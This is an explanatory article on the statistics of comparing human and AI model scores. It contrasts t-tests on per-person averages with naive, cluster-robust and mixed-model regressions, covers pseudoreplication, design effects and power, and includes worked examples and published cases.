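# Comparing humans and AI systems statistically: a t-test on per-person averages or a regression on all individual scores

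## The data and the two analyses

Researchers who compare people with AI systems ask both the same questions, score the answers and test whether the two groups' average scores differ. The questions may come from a grammar test, an exam or a set of dilemmas. The AI systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text in reply to text. Researchers usually collect several answers from each person and each model. Ten answers from one person tend to be more alike than ten answers from ten people, because one person brings the same knowledge and habits to every question. To judge how much evidence the answers provide, an analyst therefore has to decide whether to count answers or people.

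One common approach is to average each person's scores and compare the two groups' averages with a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means. The other is to keep every score and fit a regression, here an equation that predicts a score from the group it belongs to. Some researchers plan to use both. In *Confirmation bias*, an experiment on people checking an AI model's answers, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) preregistered (publicly committed to in advance) a Welch's t-test as their main analysis and a mixed model, a kind of regression, as their second.

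### The data table

A score is the number one answer receives: 1 or 0 for right or wrong, say, or a rating from 1 to 5. An item is one question, prompt or task. A run is one fresh session in which an AI model answers the items. The data table has one row per score, and its columns record who or what gave the answer, in which group and to which item. With invented ratings for two people, two runs and two items it looks like this:

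| Person or run | Group | Item | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | human | 1 | 4 |
| P1 | human | 2 | 3 |
| P2 | human | 1 | 2 |
| P2 | human | 2 | 3 |
| R1 | AI | 1 | 5 |
| R1 | AI | 2 | 4 |
| R2 | AI | 1 | 3 |
| R2 | AI | 2 | 4 |

Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the same layout, with a row for each response to one item in one session. Column names vary. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), which tested people and LLMs on the grammar of made-up words in four languages, calls the human-or-LLM variable "Agent". *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which compares human and LLM illusions about time, uses "rater" for both participants and models.

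Each person or run belongs to only one group, so all of a person's rows have the same group label. Statisticians call such scores clustered, with the person as the cluster. McNabb and Murayama (2021), in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, give an example with six ordinary and six genetically altered mice. Ten recordings from each mouse give 120 data points from 12 animals. People and models answer the same items, so each item has scores from both groups.

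The unit of analysis is whatever the analyst counts as one independent observation. Lin distinguishes it from the unit of observation, which is always the single response. An analyst who averages 20 runs of a model into one mean has 20 observations but only one unit of analysis. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, defines the unit as the level at which the experiment draws new conditions independently. In studies with people, that level is the person, however many answers each one gives. The teaching page *Independence & pseudoreplication* points out that researchers can plot their data to check for normality or equal variances, but have to work out independence from the design of the study.

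### The vocabulary of a test

The variance of a set of numbers is, roughly, their average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If researchers recruited new people and repeated a study, the group means would come out a little different. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over such imagined repetitions. For the mean of n independent observations with standard deviation s, it is s/√n, so four times as many observations halve it. For the difference between a human mean and an AI mean, the two squared standard errors add up:

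SE = √(s_H²/n_H + s_A²/n_A)

The formula holds only if the observations are independent, meaning that once the group is known, one score doesn't help predict another. It therefore matters a great deal whether n is the number of answers or the number of people.

The t statistic is the observed difference divided by its standard error, so a t of 3 means the difference is three standard errors from zero. How unusual that is depends on the degrees of freedom, which are the number of independent observations minus the number of means estimated from them. For two groups that share one variance, that is the number of observations minus two. The degrees of freedom matter because the standard error is itself an estimate, and it is less reliable in a small sample. With 2 degrees of freedom, t must exceed 4.30 in absolute value to reach the usual cut-off for significance. With 38 the threshold is 2.02,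 and with 398 it is 1.97.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic, here t, at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the calculation is true. Those assumptions include independence and the hypothesis being tested, here that people and AI have the same mean. A small p-value means the data would be unusual if all the assumptions were true, but it doesn't show which assumption is wrong. In a human-AI comparison, it can result from a real difference or from treating 200 answers from 20 people as 200 independent observations.

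By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less. The false positive rate is how often a test finds a difference when there is none. With this cut-off, the rate is 5 percent over many uses of the test if all its assumptions hold. Greenland and colleagues list as a common error the belief that 5 percent is the probability that one particular significant finding is wrong. Power is the probability, before the study begins, that the test will detect a difference of a stated size. A study with few people may lack the power to detect even a large gap, so a p-value above 0.05 does not show that people and AI perform equally well.

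A 95 percent confidence interval contains every difference that the same test would not reject at the 0.05 level. It is often more useful than the p-value alone, because the reader can see how large or small a gap is compatible with the data.

Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both observe a difference of exactly 3. The p-value is 0.13 in the trial with a standard error of 2 and 0.003 in the trial with a standard error of 1. Two analyses of a single human-AI data set can likewise estimate the same difference but produce different p-values because their standard errors differ.

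### Averaging first, then Welch's t-test

McNabb and Murayama call this the summary-statistics approach. The analyst first computes one mean per cluster, which here is a person or a run, and then applies an ordinary test to those means, as if each person had given a single score. In the small table above, the eight rows become four averages: 3.5 and 2.5 for the people, and 4.5 and 3.5 for the runs.

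Welch's t-test uses the standard error formula given earlier, with s_H² and s_A² as the variances of the averages in each group and n_H and n_A as the numbers of people and runs. Its degrees of freedom come from an approximation. Writing a for s_H²/n_H and b for s_A²/n_A,

df = (a + b)² / [a²/(n_H − 1) + b²/(n_A − 1)]

In the t-test on the four averages, the group means differ by 1.0 and the variance within each group is 0.5. The standard error is therefore √(0.5/2 + 0.5/2) = 0.71, which gives t = 1.41 with 2 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.29. With only two people and two runs, a one-point difference on a five-point scale is weak evidence that the groups differ.

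The older Student's t-test pools the two groups' variances and so assumes that they are equal. Human-AI data often violate that assumption because, as Lin notes, LLMs tend to give less variable responses than people. Welch's version estimates each group's variance separately, but it still relies on roughly normal averages or large enough groups. In simulations from the data set for *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test* (de Winter, 2025), the false positive rate of Welch's test stayed near 5 percent for normal data with unequal variances and group sizes, but rose above that for skewed data. Skew is likely when scores are close to the top of the scale, as in the made-up-word study, where four models reached 100 percent accuracy in Spanish and people averaged 95.6 percent.

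### Three regressions on all scores

The alternative keeps all eight rows. The analyst codes the group as an indicator, 0 for human and 1 for AI, and fits

score_ij = β0 + β1 × AI_i + ε_ij

where i stands for the person or run, j for the answer, and ε for whatever the group does not explain. With this coding β0 is the human mean and β1 is the AI mean minus the human mean. In the small table they are 3.0 and 1.0, and the second figure is the difference that the averages gave. The two agree because everyone gave two scores. If some people gave more scores than others, the mean over people and the mean over answers could differ, and the analyst would have to say which of them is the estimand, the exact quantity the analysis is meant to estimate.

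"Regression on all scores" can refer to three different analyses, so readers of a paper that reports only "a regression" have to guess which one it used.

The naive regression uses the equation as it is and assumes that all the ε are independent and have the same variance, regardless of who gave the answers. Moen, Fricano-Kugler and colleagues (2016) call this complete pooling in *Analyzing Clustered Data*. With two groups and no other predictors, it is the same calculation as Student's t-test on all scores, and its degrees of freedom are the number of scores minus two. For the small table, that gives 6 degrees of freedom, compared with 2 for the t-test on averages.

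A regression with cluster-robust standard errors keeps the equation and the estimate of β1 and changes only the standard error. The software adds up each person's residuals, the distances of their scores from the group mean, and then squares the total. The residuals largely cancel if a person's answers are unrelated to one another, but if the person scores high throughout, they add up to a large total and the standard error grows. The analyst has to specify the cluster, here the person, but doesn't have to explain why its scores are alike. Generalized estimating equations, which Moen and colleagues discuss as marginal models, start from the same equation for the mean. The analyst can propose a pattern for the correlation within a person, and the standard errors remain usable even if that pattern is wrong.

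The mixed model, also known as a multilevel model, changes the equation itself by adding a term for each person:

score_ij = β0 + β1 × AI_i + θ_i + ε_ij

Here θ_i is the amount by which person i's true average lies above or below the group's mean. The model treats these amounts as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ² (tau squared), the between-person variance. The variance of ε is now σ² (sigma squared), the within-person variance, which measures how much one person's scores scatter around that person's own average. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, an analyst would write the right-hand side as group + (1 | person), where (1 | person) is the random intercept θ_i. McNabb and Murayama explain that a random intercept is enough in this design because each person belongs to one group, so the data cannot show how the effect of group varies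 from person to person. Adding (1 | item) gives every item its own random term, to allow for easy and hard questions.

Moen and colleagues warn that the term "fixed effect" is confusing. In a mixed model, β1 is a fixed effect, but a "fixed-effect model" is a different analysis that replaces the random draws with a separate coefficient for every person. Analysts cannot use it to compare people with AI, because the coefficients for each person and run account for all the differences between the groups, so β1 cannot be estimated.

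When scores are either right or wrong, many researchers use a logistic version of these regressions, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong) instead of the mean score. The made-up-word study used a mixed-effects logistic regression of accuracy on Agent. Its β1 is a difference in log-odds, so readers cannot compare it directly with a difference between average percentages.

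### A running example

Suppose 20 people and 20 runs of one AI model each answer 10 items, and every answer receives a numerical rating. A table with one row per answer then has 400 rows, 200 in each group. For now, each run counts as the AI counterpart of one person.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| People; AI runs | 20; 20 |
| Scores from each person or run | 10 |
| Between-person variance, τ² | 0.25 |
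| Within-person variance, σ² | 0.75 |
| Observed difference between the group means | 0.3 |

Each variance is the same in both groups, and for the AI group "between-person" means between runs. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so people's true averages typically lie about half a point from their group's mean. One person's scores vary more, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between people, which here is τ²/(τ² + σ²) = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25. It is also the correlation between two scores from the same person. If it were zero, a person's answers would be no more alike than answers from different people in the same group. Although an ICC of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the variance within people, it is large enough that the p-values from the naive regression and the t-test on averages fall on opposite sides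 of the 0.05 cut-off.

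## What goes wrong when every answer is counted as independent

The naive regression treats the 400 rows of the running example as independent, but scores from the same person are related. Someone who knows the subject gets most questions right, and someone who reserves a rating of 5 for perfection rarely gives one. A participant who misreads the instructions probably misreads them for the whole questionnaire. Such differences between people shift all of a person's scores up or down together, and the term θ_i in the mixed model represents their combined effect.

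### The variance of a group mean

Suppose a group has n people who each give m scores. The variance of one score is τ² + σ², where τ² is the variance between people and σ² is the variance within one person's scores.

When the analyst averages a person's m scores, the ε terms partly cancel and their share of the variance shrinks to σ²/m. The θ_i does not shrink, because it is the same in all m scores. One person's average therefore has variance τ² + σ²/m. People are independent of one another, so the variance of the group mean is

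Var(group mean) = (τ² + σ²/m) / n

An analyst who counts all nm scores as independent uses a different formula:

Naive variance = (τ² + σ²) / (nm)

The first divided by the second is the design effect, a term that the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in the 1960s:

Design effect = (mτ² + σ²) / (τ² + σ²) = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The m − 1 is there because each score is correlated with m − 1 others from the same person. If the ICC is 0, the design effect is 1 and the naive formula is right. If the ICC is 1, all m of a person's scores are identical, so the design effect is m and the answers after the first add no information.

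The effective sample size is the number of scores divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent scores that would give an equally precise mean. When clusters are large, even a small ICC can make it much smaller than the actual number of scores. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, work through a medical trial with four physicians who each recruit 32 patients. The ICC is only 0.017, but the design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.017 = 1.53, so the 128 patients give a mean about as precise as 84 independent patients would.

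### The running example under both analyses

If the sample variances in the running example equal the assumed τ² of 0.25 and σ² of 0.75, the two analyses of the observed difference of 0.3 give these results.

| | Every answer counted as independent | Person or run as the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each group mean | 1.00/200 = 0.005 | 0.325/20 = 0.016 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.10 | 0.18 |
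| t | 3.0 | 1.66 |
| Degrees of freedom | 398 | 38 |
| p-value | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.06 to 0.66 |

A researcher who counts every answer as independent could report a clear gap between people and AI. Without that assumption, the data are compatible with anything from no gap to one twice as large as observed.

The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25, so the 200 scores in each group carry about as much information as 62 independent scores. The true standard error is √3.25, or about 1.8, times the one calculated as if every score were independent.

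The false positive rate can be calculated from the same numbers. In the naive test, a difference is significant when it exceeds 1.97 × 0.10, or about 0.20. If people and AI have the same true mean, the observed difference varies from study to study with a standard error of 0.18, so a difference of 0.20 is only 1.09 standard errors from zero. Chance alone produces a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 28 percent of the time, while the researcher believes the false positive rate is 5 percent.

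Correcting the naive analysis means dividing its t by 1.8, which gives the right t of 1.66, and also reducing the degrees of freedom, because the analyst has only 20 people and 20 runs from which to estimate how much people vary and how much runs vary. The p-value is 0.097 with 398 degrees of freedom and 0.104 with 38, so the reduction hardly matters in this example. It matters a lot when there are very few clusters. Killip and colleagues put the power of the four-physician trial at 61 percent instead of the planned 80, which is about right for 84 independent patients. But a t-test on the four physicians' averages has just 2 degrees of freedom, and its power would be only about 26 percent.

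### How the error grows

The table shows the false positive rate of a nominal 5 percent test. The figures are calculated from the design effect, assuming many people, equal numbers of scores and the same ICC in both groups.

| Scores per person (m) | ICC 0.01 | ICC 0.05 | ICC 0.10 | ICC 0.25 | ICC 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| 5 | 5% | 7% | 10% | 17% | 26% |
| 10 | 6% | 10% | 16% | 28% | 40% |
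| 20 | 7% | 16% | 25% | 41% | 55% |
| 50 | 11% | 29% | 42% | 59% | 70% |

The design effect does not depend on the number of people, so a naive analysis of 1,000 people has essentially the same false positive rate as one of 100. Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise, but the naive standard error also shrinks and stays too small by the same factor.

Collecting more answers from each person makes the problem worse. Suppose each person and run in the running example had 100 scores instead of 10 and the observed difference were still 0.3. The naive standard error would fall to 0.03 and t would rise to 9.5, which looks like overwhelming evidence. The correct standard error would fall only from 0.18 to 0.16, giving a t of 1.87 and a p-value of about 0.07. With 20 people and 20 runs, the correct standard error can't fall below 0.158, because the τ²/n part of the variance does not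 depend on m.

A researcher who can collect 400 answers therefore does better to spread them over more people. With 40 people and 40 runs giving five scores each, the standard error would be 0.14, and the same difference of 0.3 would have a p-value of about 0.04. Killip and colleagues find the same pattern in their trial. They calculate that 320 patients and four physicians would give 82 percent power, while 160 patients and 16 physicians would give 83 percent.

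### Pseudoreplication

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, a term the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert made widely known in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984). He used it for statistical tests of a treatment in experiments that either did not repeat the treatment or repeated it on units that were not independent. An ecologist who fertilises one pond, leaves another alone and takes 50 water samples from each has 100 samples but only two ponds. The samples can show that the ponds differ, but not that fertiliser is the reason, since any two ponds differ somewhat. Fifty runs of one AI model raise a similar question about what the runs can represent. Hurlbert examined 176 experimental studies from 1960 to 1980 and found pseudoreplication in 27 percent of them, and in 48 percent of those that used inferential statistics.

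Researchers kept making this mistake after his paper. *Consequences of ignoring clustering in linear regression* (Ntani, Inskip and colleagues, 2021) cites reviews in which only 21.5 percent of multicentre trials and 47 percent of cluster-randomised trials accounted for clustering.

Ntani and colleagues also simulated data sets with 100 clusters of 100 observations and analysed each one twice, with and without a random intercept for the cluster. Both regressions estimated the effect correctly on average, but the one without the random intercept got the standard error wrong. Its standard error was too small when the predictor varied mainly between clusters, as it does when each person or run belongs to one group. It could be too large when the predictor varied mainly within clusters, as when the same judges score both human and AI work.

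### How large the ICC is likely to be

Published ICCs mostly measure how similar people in the same group are. Killip and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.02 as the usual range in human studies, with examples from research on smoking and alcohol use among young people. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a methods paper on trials that assign whole groups of students, puts most ICCs between 0 and 0.20 and notes that the range is very wide. Neither range applies directly to several answers from one person, because two answers to a grammar test from the same person draw on the same knowledge of grammar, while two patients of the same doctor may have little in common.

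A better guide is the reliability of the test, which psychologists often report even when they do not report an ICC. Reliability is the share of the variance in people's average scores that reflects real differences between people. In the notation used here,

Reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²/m) = m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

The reliability of the ten ratings in the running example is 0.25/0.325, or 0.77. An analyst can also calculate the ICC from the reliability. If a 20-question test has a reliability of 0.80, which many researchers would consider good, its ICC is about 0.17 and the design effect is 4.2. Comparing two groups on that test as if every answer were independent would then produce false positives about a third of the time.

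The better a test is at telling people apart, the more misleading it is to count its answers as independent. An ICC near zero would justify treating them as independent, but it would also mean that the test measures almost nothing stable about the people who take it, unless those people are alike.

### A published case: the Alternative Uses Task

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 LLMs. One was the Alternative Uses Task, in which participants list up to ten uses for each of five everyday objects, such as a fork or a hammer. A program scored the originality of each use by how far its words were in meaning from the name of the object. The models averaged 0.711 and the people 0.696. Wenger and Kenett report t(2094) = −3.4 and p = 0.001, below their significance threshold of 0.01. The effect size was 0.1, so the gap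 is about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, and it is far too large for a test that counts participants. With 102 people and 22 models, it could be at most 122. Wenger and Kenett say they kept only seven models for their statistical tests, one from each family of related models, which would lower the maximum to 107. The number is larger because, according to their appendix, this test counts each individual use as an observation, so someone who filled in every blank contributed 50.

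The average number of uses per participant is harder to determine. Wenger and Kenett describe the test as Welch's, in which the degrees of freedom depend on the variance in each sample as well as the number of scores. Yet they report exactly 2,094 degrees of freedom for three different versions of the models' instructions, which would be unlikely with Welch's formula. If the figure is instead the number of scores minus two, there were 2,096 scores, or about 19 for each of 109 participants.

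The sensitivity calculation below, which is not part of the study, therefore uses both 19 and the maximum of 50. It divides the reported t by the square root of the design effect to find the ICC at which the result stops being significant. It assumes two-sided tests, equal numbers of scores and the same ICC among people and models.

| Scores per participant | ICC that removes significance at 1% | ICC that removes significance at 5% |
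|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

These are low values for answers from the same person. The two rows give nearly the same thresholds when converted to the reliability of a participant's average. The result loses significance at the 1 percent level once that reliability reaches about 0.45, and at the 5 percent level once it reaches about 0.7. A creativity test that researchers use to compare individuals should be at least that reliable. Wenger and Kenett state a one-sided hypothesis, that models score higher, and a one-sided test would stay significant with somewhat more dependence. The ICC would have to reach about 0.07 with 50 scores each, or 0.18 with 19, before the result lost significance at the 5 percent level.

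Having so few models also makes significance harder to reach. Welch's test on the averages of 102 people and seven models would have roughly 7 degrees of freedom if the averages varied as much among models as among people. With 7 degrees of freedom, two-sided significance at 1 percent requires a t above about 3.5, so a t of 3.4 would not be significant at that level even if the ICC were zero.

The p-value of 0.001 greatly overstates the evidence that people and models differ in originality, though this doesn't show that they are equally original. The difference was also tiny, and Wenger and Kenett don't emphasize it. They treat originality as a baseline and conclude that people and models are roughly equal on it, with models slightly ahead on two of the three tests and people ahead on the third.

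Their main, separate claim is that different models' answers resemble one another much more than different people's answers do. This is also the central finding of the version published in March 2026, Wenger and Kenett's *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. Duke University's account of the research for general readers, *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, leads with it. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, reports the originality result more modestly, saying that models performed at or slightly above the human average on most tasks.

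For the main claim, Wenger and Kenett's 2025 version measured the distance in meaning between the answers of every pair of people and every pair of models. On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance was 0.738 between people and 0.459 between models, with t(10078) = 19.1. These pairs are not independent either, because each of the 102 people belongs to 101 pairs for every object, so 10,078 degrees of freedom are far too many. But the gap is about 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for originality. Dependence would have to inflate the variance about 95-fold to bring a t of 19.1 down to 1.96, whereas a threefold inflation would bring a t of 3.4 down to that level.

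## The t-test on per-person averages, and when it equals a mixed model

Averaging removes the dependence between a person's answers by leaving one number per person. Whatever makes a person's answers alike affects only that person's average. If the people in a study are independent of one another, so are their averages, and the analyst can use an ordinary t-test.

### What the t-test still assumes

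Averaging deals only with dependence among scores from the same person. Twenty students from one class may have learned the same mistakes from their teacher, and their averages would then be correlated too. Runs of one AI model are a harder case, because they share everything the model learned in training.

Averaging also only partly meets the t-test's need for roughly normal data in small groups. It reduces the random variation in each person's scores, but not the differences between people. If half the participants are experts and half are novices, their averages will form two clusters however many questions they answer.

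The t-test does not require any particular pattern of correlation among a person's scores. For example, participants may get tired towards the end or give similar answers to neighbouring questions. The test directly measures how much the averages differ from person to person, which already includes the effect of such patterns.

Researchers can also summarize each person's scores with a statistic other than the mean. McNabb and Murayama suggest a bias-corrected median for response times, because a few very slow answers can dominate a person's mean. They advise choosing the summary before seeing the data, for instance by preregistering it.

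### Why the two analyses agree

A mixed model uses every score, so it might seem bound to extract more information than a t-test on averages. In the simplest human-AI comparison it doesn't. Suppose that each group has n people or runs, that each of them gives m scores, and that the model has a random intercept for the person but no terms for items:

score_ij = β0 + β1 × AI_i + θ_i + ε_ij

Each score is the sum of the person's average and the score's deviation from that average. Writing ȳ_i for the average of person i's scores and ε̄_i for the average of that person's ε terms, the two parts are

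ȳ_i = β0 + β1 × AI_i + θ_i + ε̄_i

score_ij − ȳ_i = ε_ij − ε̄_i

The group difference β1 appears only in the first line. It cancels out of the second because all of a person's scores belong to the same group. The deviations therefore show how much one person's scores vary, but not whether people and AI differ. With normal errors, the averages and the deviations are also independent, so the deviations provide no indirect information about β1 either.

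The estimates agree because every per-person average has the same variance, τ² + σ²/m. A mixed model gives more weight to people whose averages are more precise, so here it weights everyone equally. Its estimate of β1 is therefore the difference between the two groups' means of these averages, which the t-test also uses.

The standard errors take one more step. The true variance of the estimated difference is

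Var(difference) = 2 × (τ² + σ²/m) / n

The t-test estimates the part in brackets directly, as the pooled variance of the averages within the groups, s². The mixed model estimates τ² and σ² separately and then combines them. Most software does this by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which allows for the fact that the analyst has also had to estimate the group means. With equal numbers of scores, REML takes its estimate of σ² from the deviations and then obtains τ² by subtraction:

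estimated τ² = s² − (estimated σ²)/m

When the model adds (estimated σ²)/m back to calculate the standard error, the two terms cancel and leave s². Both analyses therefore give

t = (AI mean − human mean) / √(2s²/n)

with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. The cancellation fails if the subtraction gives a negative number, since a variance can't be negative and the software reports zero instead.

In the eight-row table of two people and two runs, the variance of the averages within each group is 0.5. Every score lies half a point from its person's or run's average, so the estimated σ² is 0.5 and the estimated τ² is 0.5 − 0.5/2 = 0.25. The mixed model's variance for an average is then τ² + σ²/2 = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same value the t-test uses. The mixed model on eight rows and Student's t-test on four averages therefore both give t = 1.41 with 2 degrees of freedom. The naive regression gives t =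 1.73 with 6 degrees of freedom.

The model as written has the same τ² and σ² in both groups, so it matches Student's t-test. When the groups are equally large, Welch's test gives the same t but has fewer degrees of freedom if the variances differ. The mixed model gives the same p-value as Student's test only if the software uses 2n − 2 degrees of freedom instead of comparing t with a normal distribution.

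*Summary-statistics-based power analysis* (Murayama, Usami and Sakaki, 2022) proves a more general equivalence that also covers designs with several predictors. It cautions that its standard-error formulas are exact only in large samples, because τ² and σ² must be estimated from the data. *Using Power Analysis to Choose the Unit of Randomization, Outcome, and Approach* applies a related result to a cardiovascular health trial. With clusters of equal size and no missing data, a mixed-model test with Kenward-Roger degrees of freedom, a correction for small samples, is equivalent to a classical test, so its power can be calculated exactly.

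### The same result from real software

McNabb and Murayama simulated a data set with 12 clusters of 10 scores, six clusters in each of two conditions. The mixed model and the t-test on the 12 cluster means both gave t(10) = 2.68 and p = .023. Their published variances, 0.23 between clusters and 0.51 within them, give a standard error of √(2 × (0.23 + 0.51/10)/6) = 0.31, which matches their table. By the same arithmetic, treating the 120 scores as independent would have given a t above 5.

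Moerbeek, van Breukelen and Berger (2003) ran a larger check in *A comparison between traditional methods and multilevel regression*. They generated scores for 70 school classes of 12 pupils, modelled on a smoking-prevention trial, and assigned each whole class to one of two treatments.

| Analysis | t | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed model | 2.285 | 68 | .025 |
| t-test on class means | 2.284 | 68 | .025 |
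| Naive regression | 3.317 | 838 | .001 |

Moerbeek and colleagues fitted the mixed model in one program and ran the other two analyses in another, but the first two rows differ only in the third decimal place.

The two methods also nearly agree when each person's scores are summarized by something other than a mean. *Estimating the Distribution of True Rates of Visual Field Progression in Glaucoma* analyzed simulated eye-disease trials with both a mixed model and a t-test on each patient's rate of decline. The two analyses disagreed about significance in 16 of 40,000 simulations.

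### The dispute over power

Many researchers nevertheless believe that averaging wastes data. An influential source of that belief is *A solution to dependency*, a 2014 article by Aarts, Verhage and colleagues. It found several observations per animal, cell or other research object in 53 percent of 314 neuroscience papers. The article warned against treating such observations as independent, and it also reported that averaging could reduce a study's power by up to 40 percent compared with a mixed model. That figure came from simulations with 10 to 82 clusters of five observations each.

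All those clusters were the same size, so according to the algebra there should have been no loss. McNabb and Murayama traced the discrepancy to the likelihood-ratio test that the 2014 simulations used for the mixed model. This test measures how much better the model fits with the group term than without it, and compares the improvement with a threshold that is right only when there are many clusters. With few clusters the threshold is too lenient, so the test gives a significant result more often, whether or not there is a real difference.

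The size of the problem can be worked out for equal clusters. With G clusters in total, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

LR = G × ln(1 + t²/(G − 2))

where t is the ordinary t statistic on the cluster means. A result counts as significant when LR exceeds 3.84. The table converts that rule into the t it requires, leaving aside samples in which the estimated τ² is zero.

| Clusters in total | t needed in the t-test | t needed in the likelihood-ratio test | False positive rate of the likelihood-ratio test |
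|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.31 | 1.94 | 8.9% |
| 40 | 2.02 | 1.96 | 5.8% |
| 82 | 1.99 | 1.96 | 5.4% |

With ten clusters, the likelihood-ratio test has a looser threshold than a 5 percent test should. This makes it more likely to detect a real difference, but a t-test with a p-value cut-off of 0.089 would have the same power.

When McNabb and Murayama repeated the simulations, the likelihood-ratio test again had more power with few clusters and produced too many false positives. The mixed model with REML and a t statistic controlled the false positive rate and matched the t-test on averages whenever the model fitted without warnings. The problem did not appear in the original simulations because they measured false positives separately, and only with a reasonably large number of clusters.

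The figure of 40 percent also exaggerated the loss, because it was a proportion of the mixed model's power. McNabb and Murayama give the example of a fall from 8 percent power to 7 percent, which is only one percentage point but a proportional loss of 12.5 percent. Proportional losses look largest when both analyses have low power.

In a later article, *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015) accept that cluster means are independent observations suitable for standard tests. They still prefer mixed models, arguing that these use all the available information and have the most power. They simulated a design in which every cluster contributes scores to both conditions, and found that averaging kept the false positive rate correct and lost power only with ten clusters. Those results don't carry over to a comparison in which each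 person or run belongs to one group, where the individual scores add no information about the group difference beyond the averages.

### What averages leave out

Bloom, Thieu and Bolger (2022), in *Commentary on Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data*, agree that averaging does not automatically reduce power, but they dispute that it can work as well as or better than a mixed model. Their objections concern unequal numbers of answers, fitting errors (which they say largely disappear with Bayesian methods), and what a researcher wants to learn. A t-test estimates the average difference, while a mixed model also estimates how much people vary around their group's average.

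The spread of the averages is a poor substitute for that second estimate because it includes the scatter of each person's answers as well as real differences between people. In the running example, the averages have a variance of 0.325, while the true variance between people is 0.25. Suppose the true AI mean is 0.3 higher than the human mean, and a researcher wants to know what share of people have a true average below the AI mean. The correct answer is 73 percent, but using the spread of the averages gives 70 percent with ten answers per person and 65 percent with two.

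An analyst who has kept the original scores can correct this by subtracting (estimated σ²)/m from the variance of the averages, as REML does. Readers can't make this correction if a paper publishes only the averages. Bloom and colleagues are right that a t-test alone shows little about how people differ, but this is no reason to distrust its result for the average gap.

A t-test on averages also can't include predictors that vary within a person, such as question length or position in the test. Moerbeek and colleagues point out that averaging over a cluster (here, a person) reduces the within-cluster part of such a predictor to zero. They generally recommend mixed models for this reason and because real clusters are seldom equal in size, even though the two analyses agreed in their balanced example. McNabb and Murayama add that averaging can't handle two crossed sources of random variation.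 Human-AI studies have this structure if the researcher treats both people and test questions as samples, and the t-test and mixed model are no longer equivalent once the model lets the gap between people and AI vary from question to question.

Right-or-wrong answers are another exception. McNabb and Murayama recommend a generalized mixed model, such as a logistic one, for binary data, including comparisons of proportions. With enough people, a t-test on each person's percentage correct can still test whether the mean percentages differ, but it will not give the same result as a logistic mixed model.

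### More people or more answers each

The formula 2 × (τ² + σ²/m)/n is also useful for planning a study. Adding people reduces the whole expression, while adding answers per person reduces only σ²/m. The table shows the resulting power in the running example, with a true difference of 0.3 and equal numbers of people and AI runs.

| People or runs in each group | Answers from each | Standard error | Power |
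|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.180 | 37% |
| 40 | 10 | 0.127 | 64% |
| 20 | 20 | 0.170 | 41% |
| 20 | 100 | 0.160 | 45% |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.158 | 46% |

Doubling the number of people adds 27 percentage points of power, while doubling the answers per person adds only 4, even though both produce 400 answers in each group. With 20 people and 20 runs, the power to detect the difference would stay below 50% no matter how many questions each one answered.

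The reliability of the per-person averages determines how close a study is to that floor. Asking each person more questions can reduce the variance of the group difference by at most a fraction equal to 1 minus the reliability. In the running example, averages over ten answers have a reliability of 0.77, so unlimited further questions would remove at most 23 percent of the variance, while doubling the number of people would remove half. On a short or noisy test with a reliability of 0.3, more questions could remove up to 70 percent, so they would be well worth adding.

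A researcher can also fix the power and calculate how many people are needed. The approximate numbers below give 80 percent power to detect the same difference of 0.3.

| Answers from each person or run | People or runs in each group | Answers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 176 |
| 2 | 110 | 220 |
| 5 | 71 | 355 |
| 10 | 58 | 580 |
| 20 | 52 | 1,040 |
| 50 | 48 | 2,400 |

The first few extra answers save many people, but going from 20 answers to 50 saves only four people per group and more than doubles the number of answers. One answer per person needs the fewest answers overall, which would be the best design if recruiting people cost nothing. Since recruitment usually does cost something, there is a best number in between:

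best m = √((cost of recruiting a person / cost of one answer) × (σ²/τ²))

In the running example, σ²/τ² is 3. If recruiting a person costs as much as collecting 12 answers, the best number of answers per person is √(12 × 3) = 6.

These calculations require estimates of τ² and σ², which papers often don't report. Murayama and colleagues show that researchers can instead use the t and sample size from a similar earlier study, because t grows with the square root of the number of people if the number of answers per person stays the same. Eighty percent power requires an expected t of about 2.8. If a pilot study with 20 people and 20 runs gave the running example's t of 1.66, the estimated sample size would be 20 × (2.8/1.66)², or about 57 in each group.

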